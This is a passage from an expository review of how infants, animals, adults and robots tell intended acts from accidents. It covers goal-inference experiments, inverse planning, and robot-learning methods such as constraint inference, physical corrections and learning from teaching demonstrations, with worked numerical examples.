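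The dispute is unresolved, but newer evidence suggests that goals matter to what infants copy. Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, tracked the eyes of 104 12-month-olds while an adult took a hat off a toy pig and put it back on. How early the infants looked at the place where the hat was going was related to their later copying of the adult. General cognitive development explained part of this link. The study, which included two of Beisert's co-authors, shows that infants can anticipate a goal, but it does not test whether they consider what else the adult could have done.

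### Unwilling or unable

Another method does not require copying, so researchers can use it with animals. A person repeatedly offers something and fails to hand it over, either because they are teasing or because they can't. Infants from nine months react more impatiently to teasing, according to a study by Behne and colleagues that Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Unwilling or unable?*

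When 12 zoo chimpanzees took a similar test that used food, the results depended on the measure. They left sooner when a person teased them than when the person clumsily dropped the food, but not significantly sooner than when something blocked the food from reaching them. They begged more when teased than when the food was blocked, but not more than when the person was clumsy. Völter and colleagues list capuchin monkeys, horses, Tonkean macaques and grey parrots among the other animals that have reacted differently to teasing than to inability, though the parrot study had only three birds.

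In *Distinguishing intentional from accidental actions in orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus), chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Call and Tomasello (1998) had apes and children choose between two boxes, one of which held a reward. The apes and children first learned to use a cue to find the reward. In the test, a person put a marker on the box with the reward and also dropped it, apparently by accident, on the empty one. Chimpanzees, orangutans and two- and three-year-old children all tended to choose the box marked on purpose, the three-year-olds most reliably.

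The preference was strongest in the first trials, so the animals probably did not learn it during the test. But a marker that someone sets down looks different from one that falls, and if the apes had already learned to follow the sight of a hand placing something, they would choose correctly without understanding that the other marking was an accident. Povinelli, Perilloux and colleagues (1998), in *Young and juvenile chimpanzees' (Pan troglodytes) reactions to intentional versus accidental and inadvertent actions*, tested how chimpanzees respond to people whose deliberate and accidental acts had equally bad results. They found little evidence that the chimpanzees treated the two differently.

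*Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann, Keller and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a woman fed 51 pet dogs through a gap in a transparent partition, then stopped handing over the food. She either pulled it away and said "ha-ha!", dropped it and said "oops!", or found the gap closed and said "oh!". The food always ended up on her side, but the dogs could walk round the partition to get it. The researchers expected them to wait longer before doing so if she had withheld it on purpose. On average, 43% of a dog's total waiting time came after she pulled the food away, 32% after she dropped it and 25% after she found the gap closed.

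Schünemann and colleagues suggest several simpler explanations. The dogs may have responded to the experimenter's tone of voice, or learned at home that they won't get food that someone pulls away. The experimenter knew which condition she was acting out, so she may have given other signals without realising it. Movement alone is a less likely explanation, because she moved in much the same way when teasing as when the gap was closed.

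Völter and colleagues removed some of these cues. In two experiments with 96 dogs in total, the dogs could not reach the dropped food. In the first, the experimenter wore a mask, kept a neutral expression and said nothing during the tests. The dogs again behaved differently, this time reacting more impatiently to teasing, and computer tracking of their movements also showed the difference. The two studies' results are more consistent than they seem, because a dog that doesn't expect to get the food has reason to hold back if it could walk round and take it, but to give up and leave if it can only wait to be fed.

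The dogs in the later study showed no measurable preference between the experimenters afterwards. They can tell a teasing movement from a failed one without relying on words, but there is no sign that they concluded anything about the person. An observer who wants to predict what an agent will do next needs to draw conclusions about the agent as well as the movement.

### Adults and inverse planning

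In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that adults infer goals much as inverse reinforcement learning programs do. In their account, an observer works out how an agent would plan to reach each possible goal, then reasons back from the agent's moves to its goal.

In one experiment, people saw a character moving through a simple maze with several marked goals and judged how likely each goal was at various points along its path. Their judgements closely matched the probabilities from a model that inferred the goal from the path, and the match improved when the model allowed for the character changing its goal on the way. If the character walks past a gap in a wall that leads straight to one of the goals, that goal becomes less likely, even if the character is still getting closer to it, because an agent that wanted it would have used the gap.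 A rule based only on the direction of movement would miss this.

The character in the maze always moved the way it chose to, so the match between people and the model does not show that people allow for wind as the model would.

People can also use intent to learn how the world works. Teo and Ong (2021), in *Learning from Agentic Actions*, showed 171 adults an animation in which a door opened nine seconds after someone pushed a blue box and then a pink one. Their model assumes that an agent who wants the door open and knows how it works will push only the boxes that matter, apart from an occasional unnecessary move. Pushing both is therefore evidence that both are needed. If the agent has no such goal, the pushes are weaker evidence about how the door works, and the model favours simpler explanations in which one box was enough.

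Intent affected what people thought had caused the door to open. Some people saw a person push the boxes, and others saw a robot vacuum cleaner do the same. Those who saw the person were more likely to think that pushing the blue box and then the pink one had opened the door. In a third version, the person pushed the blue box and the robot pushed the pink one, and more people thought the blue box alone had opened the door.

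Teo and Ong compared the model's distribution of answers with people's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was only 0.01 when the agent was a person, though Teo and Ong had used people's answers in that case to choose one of the model's settings. It was 0.16 when the agent was a robot vacuum cleaner, because the model was built on the assumption that the robot had no intentions, which participants did not share. When asked how likely the agent was to have intended to open the door, participants gave the robot an average of 5.66 out of 7 and the person 6.38.

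### Do people see too much intent?

The vacuum cleaner is a mild example of people's well-documented tendency to see agents or purposes where there are none. Adults readily describe simple animated shapes as agents. Fields cites a study in which V-shaped figures that seemed hostile made it harder for people to track several moving objects. In another study, professional physical scientists accepted purpose-based explanations of natural events when they had to answer quickly. Fields suggests that people need an extra step of reasoning to attribute an event to a mechanism rather than an agent, which would explain why they do so less often in a hurry.

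People sometimes mistake a person's accident for a deliberate act, which is a different error from seeing an agent where there is none. Evelyn Rosset tested for this mistake in *It's No Accident* (2008). Participants read sentences about acts that are usually accidental but can be done on purpose, and judged which each one was. Those who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" more often than those who had longer. Rosset concluded that people first assume an act was intended and need time and effort to reject that assumption.

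Later evidence is mixed. In 2010, Bègue and colleagues reported that people who had drunk alcohol were also more likely to see such acts as intended, as one would expect if alcohol makes the initial assumption of intent harder to reject. But in 2012, Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow reported that people were no more likely to infer that an act was intentional than unintentional.

Even if the bias is real, it may come from a sensible assumption, since most of what people do in a day is intentional. Suppose that 19 acts in 20 are, and that the details of one event are ten times as probable if it was an accident. The odds are still 19 to 10 that it was intentional. The mistake is applying the figure for all acts to a kind that is usually an accident, such as falling downstairs. An observer who thinks that robots generally end up where they mean to go could make the same mistake about a robot on lava.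 In the earlier example, where few robots wanted lava, most of those that landed on it were trying to reach the charger.

A bad outcome can push judgements in the same direction, as Knobe found with the chairman who harmed the environment.

### Cues for an observer

An observer of the windy grid could use several of the cues that matter in these experiments, but each can mislead:

| Cue | What it might look like on the grid | How it can mislead |
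|---|---|---|
| Effort | The robot drives its wheels hard against a gust that is pushing it towards red | A jammed wheel can also make a robot strain |
| Correction | The robot leaves red at once and heads for yellow again | A robot that takes red for paint sees nothing to correct |
| Surprise | The robot stops and sounds an alarm when it touches red | An agent can fake surprise, and an observer may react to the sound without understanding it |
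| Repetition | The robot enters red again and again, from different directions | A steady wind or a lasting false belief can produce the same record |
| Available alternatives | The robot crosses red although an equally short dry route is open | The robot may not know about the other route |

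## What robots should conclude from accidents

A robot that misjudges people's intent may repeat their accidents or ignore something they wanted it to learn. This problem arises when a robot learns a task from recorded demonstrations, and also when it works beside someone and has only a second or two to interpret what they did.

### A reward that leads through lava

A robot can learn to enter a hazard even from demonstrations that contain no accidents. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fitted a reward function to successful trips. It kept the robot off the lava until they removed a charging tile, and then it sent the robot straight through it. A made-up example with the same discount of 0.69 per move shows how this can happen.

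Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for charging, which ends the trip, and a reward of −1 for touching lava. One charger is three moves away. Another is four moves away if the robot crosses a lava tile on its second move, or eight moves away if it goes around the lava.

| Trip | Value |
|---|---|
| Near charger, three moves | 10 × 0.69³ = 3.29 |
| Far charger, through lava | 10 × 0.69⁴ − 0.69² = 1.79 |
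| Far charger, going round | 10 × 0.69⁸ = 0.51 |

The robot goes to the near charger if it can. Without that charger, its best trip is through the lava. A lava penalty above about 3.7 would make it go round, but the original demonstrations give little reason to choose such a penalty, because a robot that maximises its reward will make the same trip to the near charger whether the penalty is 0, 1 or 100.

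Penalizing delay less can also solve the problem. In this example, a discount factor of 0.95 is not enough, but 0.99 is. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues accept that someone could search for a discount factor that works, but object that this would defeat the purpose of learning the task automatically.

A task specification avoids the trade-off. Under "reach yellow and never touch red", the four-move trip fails and the eight-move trip succeeds, so the shorter trip has no advantage however much delay matters. The specification still needs a time limit that allows eight moves. It also gives no guidance after a failure. Once a gust has blown a robot onto lava, the robot has broken the rule for good, so the rule gives it no reason to climb off. Its designer has to add one, for example by also asking the robot to keep any contact short.

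### Rules that nobody may break

A robot can learn a rule such as "never touch red" by noticing where demonstrators don't go. This is called constraint inference. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do it in four steps:

1. Start from a known reward, such as a preference for short routes, and calculate how probable each path would be if nothing were forbidden.
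2. For each possible rule, such as "never enter this tile" or "never move diagonally", add up the probability of the paths it forbids.
3. Discard any rule that a demonstration breaks.
4. Adopt the remaining rule that forbids the most probability, and repeat until a further rule would barely improve the fit.

The fourth step works because forbidding some paths makes the others more probable. If a rule forbids a share m of the expected paths, each demonstration that obeys it becomes 1/(1 − m) times as probable. Suppose half of all robots would cross red if they were free to. Ten demonstrations that all avoid red are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable if red is forbidden. The stopping condition matters because the best-fitting rule forbids everything the demonstrators didn't happen to do.

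Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and used walks across the empty space to learn how people move when nothing is in the way. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, though it also marked three squares that were not part of it. In a simulated test, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move the agents would rarely have made because they were heading right.

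Accidents cause errors in the third step. If a gust blows an eleventh robot onto red, its path has zero probability under "never touch red", so the program discards the rule even though the other ten robots obeyed it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this, and say that relaxing the requirement that every demonstration obey the rule would help when nobody has labelled the demonstrations as successes or failures.

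Removing the bad runs first distorts the record in another way. If a gust of wind replaces one move in ten and people throw away every run that ends in lava, moving past lava will look perfectly safe in the remaining runs. Scobee and Sastry describe a correction in an appendix. It assumes that runs which broke a rule are missing from the record, and adjusts both the apparent effects of each action and how often the agent seems to choose it. The correction requires knowing how likely each action was to lead to a forbidden state, so a robot that knows nothing about the wind cannot use it.

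### Making room for accidents

The simplest fix is to treat an entry into red as unlikely under the rule rather than impossible. Suppose wind pushes robots that are trying to avoid red onto it in one run out of 20, while robots with no such rule land on it in half their runs. Ten clean runs and one entry then favour the rule by (0.95/0.5)¹⁰ × (0.05/0.5), or about 61 to 1. Without the eleventh run the figure would be 613 to 1, so the accident weakens the case for the rule but doesn't destroy it. An observer who also knows which directions the robot picked can judge more accurately, because the effect of the gust cancels out of the ratio and only the robot's choices count.

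McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, use the causal entropy method to account for chance when inferring constraints. Their program estimates both what the expert is avoiding and how much risk the expert tolerates. It needs both because a robot that takes the middle row past the lava may not be avoiding lava at all, or may be avoiding it but accepting a small chance of falling in.

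Other researchers have relaxed the rule itself. The method in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) learns a limit on the average total cost of a run instead of forbidding certain moves outright, which allows for sensor noise and occasional violations by an expert. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) assigns different costs to different tiles, actions and colours.

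However, a limit on the average doesn't distinguish accidents from choices. If wind blows the demonstrator onto lava in one demonstration out of ten, a robot might learn that it may touch lava once every ten runs. In still air, where it has no accidents, it could use this allowance to take short cuts across the lava. To prevent that, the robot has to know that the wind pushed the demonstrators onto the lava.

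*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests how well programs infer a rule from demonstrations that break it. The experimenters produced the violations by making the simulated experts sometimes act at random, which imitates bad choices. If a strong wind had caused the violations instead, the demonstrations would show sensible actions followed by bad results.

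People can also help by saying which runs were worse. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask people to rank groups of demonstrations, which is less work than comparing every pair. Someone might put the clean runs in the top group, those that briefly touched lava in the next, and those that stayed on lava at the bottom. The accidents then help the robot learn the rule and how serious each violation is.

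In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations*, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) had demonstrators guide a robot arm carrying a pepper shaker across a table of kitchenware. "Careful" demonstrators kept away from every object, "normal" ones avoided only cups, and "aggressive" ones took the shortest path. Each gave some examples that met their own standard and some that deliberately broke it. The program identified the type of demonstrator correctly in 99% of cases. It could also test whether an object mattered to each type by adding it to the scene and checking whether the acceptable paths changed. A path close to a plate is an error by the careful standard but not by the aggressive one, so a robot can't recognise an error from the path alone.

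More recent systems vary in how they treat poor demonstrations. The supervised method of Schwarzer and colleagues (2025) learns what clumsy behaviour usually means from examples with known goals, and the method of Fahim and colleagues (2026) allows for a fixed number of recording errors. But *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) considers only rules that hold in every demonstration. If a person packing boxes drops one orange in the wrong place and leaves it there, the program will discard the rule about oranges, just as Scobee and Sastry's would discard the rule about lava.

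### What was the thrower aiming at?

A robot working beside someone can't wait for ten more demonstrations, but it can watch how the person reacts. Surendran and Wagner studied this in *That was not what I was aiming at!* (2022), in which 10 people threw a ball at a three-by-three grid of targets. An experimenter called out a target before each throw. Of 1,227 throws, 582 missed the called target, and 192 of those missed the whole grid. The best thrower hit the right target 74% of the time and the worst 26%.

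Surendran and Wagner call all 582 throws mistakes, though most were presumably slips, in which the thrower aimed at the right target but missed. Earlier studies of the same task kept only throws that hit the intended target, so a program that predicted the outcome seemed to be predicting intent. In the new study, only 645 (62%) of the 1,035 throws that hit the grid hit the intended target.

Their program works from video of the thrower:

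1. It finds the moment when the throwing arm finishes speeding up.
2. It uses the ball's position in the frames around that moment to predict which target the ball will hit.
3. It examines the thrower's face for one second, starting about a third of a second after the throw, to judge whether the throw went as intended. For this it uses a network that other researchers had trained to recognise seven facial expressions.
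4. If the throw seems to have gone as intended, it names the target from step 2. Otherwise it consults a table of past misses and names the target that people had most often been aiming at when they hit that one by mistake.

The table helps because misses follow a pattern. Someone who hits the top right target by mistake was probably not aiming at the bottom left. For mistaken throws, the table identified the intended target 45% of the time, compared with 11% for a version that treated all targets as equally likely. Separate tables for each thrower did worse, at 37%, probably because some people had made too few throws.

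Two people attempted the same judgements from the same videos. These are the results for the camera facing the thrower, where the score for spotting mistakes is a correlation, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement:

| Judgement | Program | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which target the ball hit | 34% | 43% | 11% |
| Whether the throw was a mistake | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Which target the thrower aimed at | 25% | 33% | 11% |

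The program was better than the people at spotting mistakes in videos filmed from the front, but from the side its score fell to 0.05, while theirs was 0.23. The human figures are rough because only two people judged 50 videos from each angle.

Most of the difficulty came from the camera's position. The camera faced the thrower, and the ball left the picture after four to six frames, so the program often got the outcome wrong before inferring intent. A robot that could see the targets would be right 62% of the time on these throws just by assuming that people hit what they aim at.

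Reading faces this well would not improve on assuming that the thrower aimed at the target the ball hit. If the program recognises successful throws and mistakes equally well, a score of 0.29 means that it is right about 65% of the time. When it reports a mistake, the probability that the throw was a mistake rises from 38% to about 53%. The table identifies the intended target in 45% of mistakes, so the target it gives has about a 24% chance of being the intended one, compared with 47% for the target the ball hit. The robot should therefore not act on the table yet, but it has good reason to ask the thrower what they were aiming at.

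Surendran and Wagner's tests also left out the 192 throws that missed the grid, a third of all mistakes. They argue that this did not unbalance the data, because people were about equally likely to miss the grid whichever target they aimed at. But the program remains untested on the worst throws, where help may be most useful.

Faces also reveal less in easier tasks. Surendran and Wagner expect little reaction from someone who is placing a ball in a box with no time pressure. A person acting on a false belief may not react until much later. Someone who puts salt in their coffee, thinking it is sugar, will look content until the first sip.

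If the face shows nothing, a robot can still use the movement. *Cognitive Modeling of Human Intention Recognition* (Bonchek-Dokow, 2011) proposes a program that judges whether the thing it is watching can have intentions, whether its behaviour was intentional, and whether it succeeded. If it failed, the program lists the results that the objects make likely and picks the one that the movements would have served most efficiently. In tests with geometric shapes, this predicted people's guesses about the goal better than picking the result closest to where the movement stopped.

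### Pushes and bumps

People also correct robots by pushing them, and a deliberate push can have accidental effects. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table, and someone pushes the arm down, accidentally tilting the cup. If the robot learns from everything that changed, it will carry the next cup lower but tilted. In Anscombe's terms, the same push was intentional under the description "lowering the cup" but not under the description "tilting the cup".

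*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) calls these side effects unintended corrections, and describes a remedy that Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues introduced in 2018. The robot scores each path on a few features, such as the cup's height and tilt, and gives each feature a weight. Normally, a correction changes each weight in proportion to how much the push changed its feature. With the remedy, the robot assumes that the person meant to change only one feature at a time, works out which one, and changes only that feature's weight. If the push lowered the cup by half of its height range and tilted it by a fifth of its tilt range, the robot would probably conclude that the person meant to change the height.

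The person can correct the tilt a moment later, since the assumption applies to each moment separately. But someone who wants to change both the height and the tilt will have to push more than once.

A robot can also misread a push because it has no feature for what the person cares about. For example, someone might push the arm away from a laptop when the robot's only features are height and tilt. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) addresses this by estimating the rationality parameter separately for each correction. If the push is an efficient way to change a known feature, the estimate is high and the robot learns from it. If no known feature explains the push, the estimate is close to zero and the robot learns almost nothing. Robots that treated all corrections as equally rational learned much that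 people had not meant to teach, because even pushes that no known feature explained had changed the height or tilt.

The same estimate should give some protection against accidental bumps, since an elbow that catches the robot's arm is unlikely to move it efficiently towards anything. But a bump that pushes the arm straight down would look just like a good correction.

What a person does next can help show whether they meant an earlier action. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, found that people conveyed what they wanted better when the robot considered their corrections as a sequence than when it treated each correction separately or used only the final path. If someone pushes the robot's arm down, tilting the cup it holds, and then straightens the cup, the second push is evidence that they didn't mean to tilt it. *Enhancing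 Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also considers when a person steps in, and notes that most earlier work considered only how the person changed the robot's movement.

All these methods assume that the robot has already recognised a push as a correction. To do that, it has to detect the contact and decide what sort it was. *SixthSense* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that estimates forces all over its body from its joint sensors. In one demonstration, a person pulls the robot's arm to tell it to stand up, and in another, the robot treats contact as a warning of danger. Simple programmed rules determine its response in each case. Under such a rule, a coat that catches on the arm could have the same effect as a command.

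Timing rules are useful but limited. In the experiments for *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people in virtual reality touched a robot to move it out of the way or thank it for a cake. The researchers counted a gesture as finished after two seconds without contact, a threshold they chose after informal testing. This rule separates one deliberate gesture from the next, but it doesn't show whether a touch was deliberate, because the participants were all responding to a prompt.

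A robot can respond safely to a touch before it knows what the touch meant. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that robots prevent unwanted contact where they can, and limit the harm from contact that is intended or unavoidable. The robot can stop or soften its movement at the first touch, regardless of who caused it or why, and decide afterwards whether there was anything to learn. Stopping for an accidental bump delays the robot by a few seconds, but learning from one could change how it carries every cup.

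### Showing and doing

Demonstrators can make their intentions easier to read. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, compare people who are simply doing a task with people who are showing someone else how to do it. Their model of showing has three steps. It calculates how someone merely doing the task would behave for each possible goal, then what an observer would infer from each path, and finally favours the paths that lead the observer to the right answer:

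P(path | goal, showing) ∝ P(goal | path, assuming doing)^α

α measures how strongly a demonstrator favours routes that make the goal clearest. Suppose two routes to a charger are equally short, and a person simply doing the task takes each half the time. A person heading for a different goal takes the first route with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1. If both goals are equally likely at the start, an observer who sees the first route gives the charger a probability of 0.56, and one who sees the second gives it 0.83. A person demonstrating the task takes the second route 60% of the time when α is 1 and 88% of the time when α is 5.

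People do something similar. In the first experiment, 59 people moved round a grid with three possible goals. Those who had to show a partner where the reward was chose the more revealing path in an average of 1.82 trials out of three, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it. In the second, 58 people crossed a grid where orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or cost points. Those who were showing went out of their way to visit safe colours and sometimes went back and forth over them. They revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned the true rewards better from those who were showing, even though it treated everyone as only doing the task.

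An observer who knows that someone is teaching can also learn from what they leave out, but this goes wrong if they aren't teaching. Suppose an orange tile lies just beside a person's route, and consider how often they would pass it by:

| | If orange is safe | If orange is dangerous | Evidence of danger from one trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 90% | 99% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Showing the task | 20% | 99% | 4.95 to 1 |

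These figures are invented, but the pattern follows from the model, because a teacher who knew that orange was safe would probably step on it to show that. If the person makes three trips without stepping on orange, an observer who assumes they are teaching will believe that the evidence favours danger by 121 to 1. If the person was just going about their business, the correct ratio is 1.3 to 1.

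Avoiding a harmless tile wastes time, but the same assumption can also make a hazard look safe. Suppose the wind blows a robot onto a red tile, the robot climbs off, and the wind blows it back. To an observer who sees only the robot's positions, this looks like someone crossing the tile repeatedly to show that it is safe. The standard program benefited from demonstrations meant to teach, even though it did not account for teaching, so a robot that is unsure whether someone is teaching should probably assume that they are only doing the task.

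Exaggerated movements are a clue that someone thinks they are teaching, even if the robot is not learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness still led people to exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. A robot that looks attentive may therefore change the behaviour it is trying to interpret.

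### Marking what mattered and checking the result

Demonstrators can tell a robot why they did something instead of leaving it to work out the reason. If a cup always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether to reach for the cup or for the place beside the bowl. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) lets people attach small markers to the objects that matter and name them aloud. The program blacks out everything else in the training images and learns to act from what remains. A second network then learns to extract the same information from ordinary images, so the robot doesn't need markers or speech once it has learned the task.

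Ten people used this method to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes they gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech, or about 11 without. Dai and colleagues then trained robots on seven minutes of each kind of data. The robots trained with markers and speech succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained on demonstrations alone. Eight of the ten people had worked with robots before, so beginners might find it harder to know what to mark.

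Marking also helps with some accidents. If someone knocks the bowl while reaching for the cup, the robot will ignore it, because nobody marked the bowl. But people may forget to mark a hazard they avoid without thinking. Someone who marks only the robot and the charger on the windy grid would black out the lava, and the robot would have no reason to learn to recognise it.

People often leave things out when they describe what they want. To measure how much, Cuellar and colleagues showed 35 people eight arrangements of coloured objects in and around a box. All eight followed the same 12 rules about which objects touched or lay north, south, east or west of others. Each person made eight arrangements of their own that followed any patterns they had noticed, described the patterns in their own words, and then wrote them as formal rules. On average, a given rule appeared in 61% of the descriptions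 and 28% of the sets of formal rules, while a program inferred it from 92% of people's arrangements.

To decide whether a pattern was deliberate, the program calculates how likely it is to have arisen by chance. It scatters the objects at random and counts how many fit the pattern. Suppose each of eight arrangements contains three oranges. If a randomly placed orange fits a pattern 80% of the time, all 24 will fit it by chance with probability 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%. This is below the program's 5% limit, so it accepts the pattern as a rule. At 90%, the probability is about 8%, so the program ignores the pattern. The calculation treats each orange as independent of the others, which Cuellar and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

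A person may not care about a pattern even if it is unlikely to arise by chance. For each of the last three rules, only 3% of people mentioned it in their descriptions, but the program inferred it from 74% to 88% of people's arrangements. People may have been following rules they couldn't put into words, or they may have been copying the overall look of the examples and produced these patterns as a side effect.

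Cuellar and colleagues checked the results by showing each person two new arrangements that a computer had produced, one from the rules it had inferred and one from the formal rules that the person had written. People generally agreed that the first matched the patterns in their own arrangements and disagreed that the second did. This check is practical because a picture is easier to judge than a formula. However, a robot cannot learn that a rule is unnecessary by showing a picture that follows every inferred rule. It would have to show an arrangement that breaks just one rule and ask whether the person minds. On the windy grid, it could show a route that crosses a single red tile and ask whether that would be all right.
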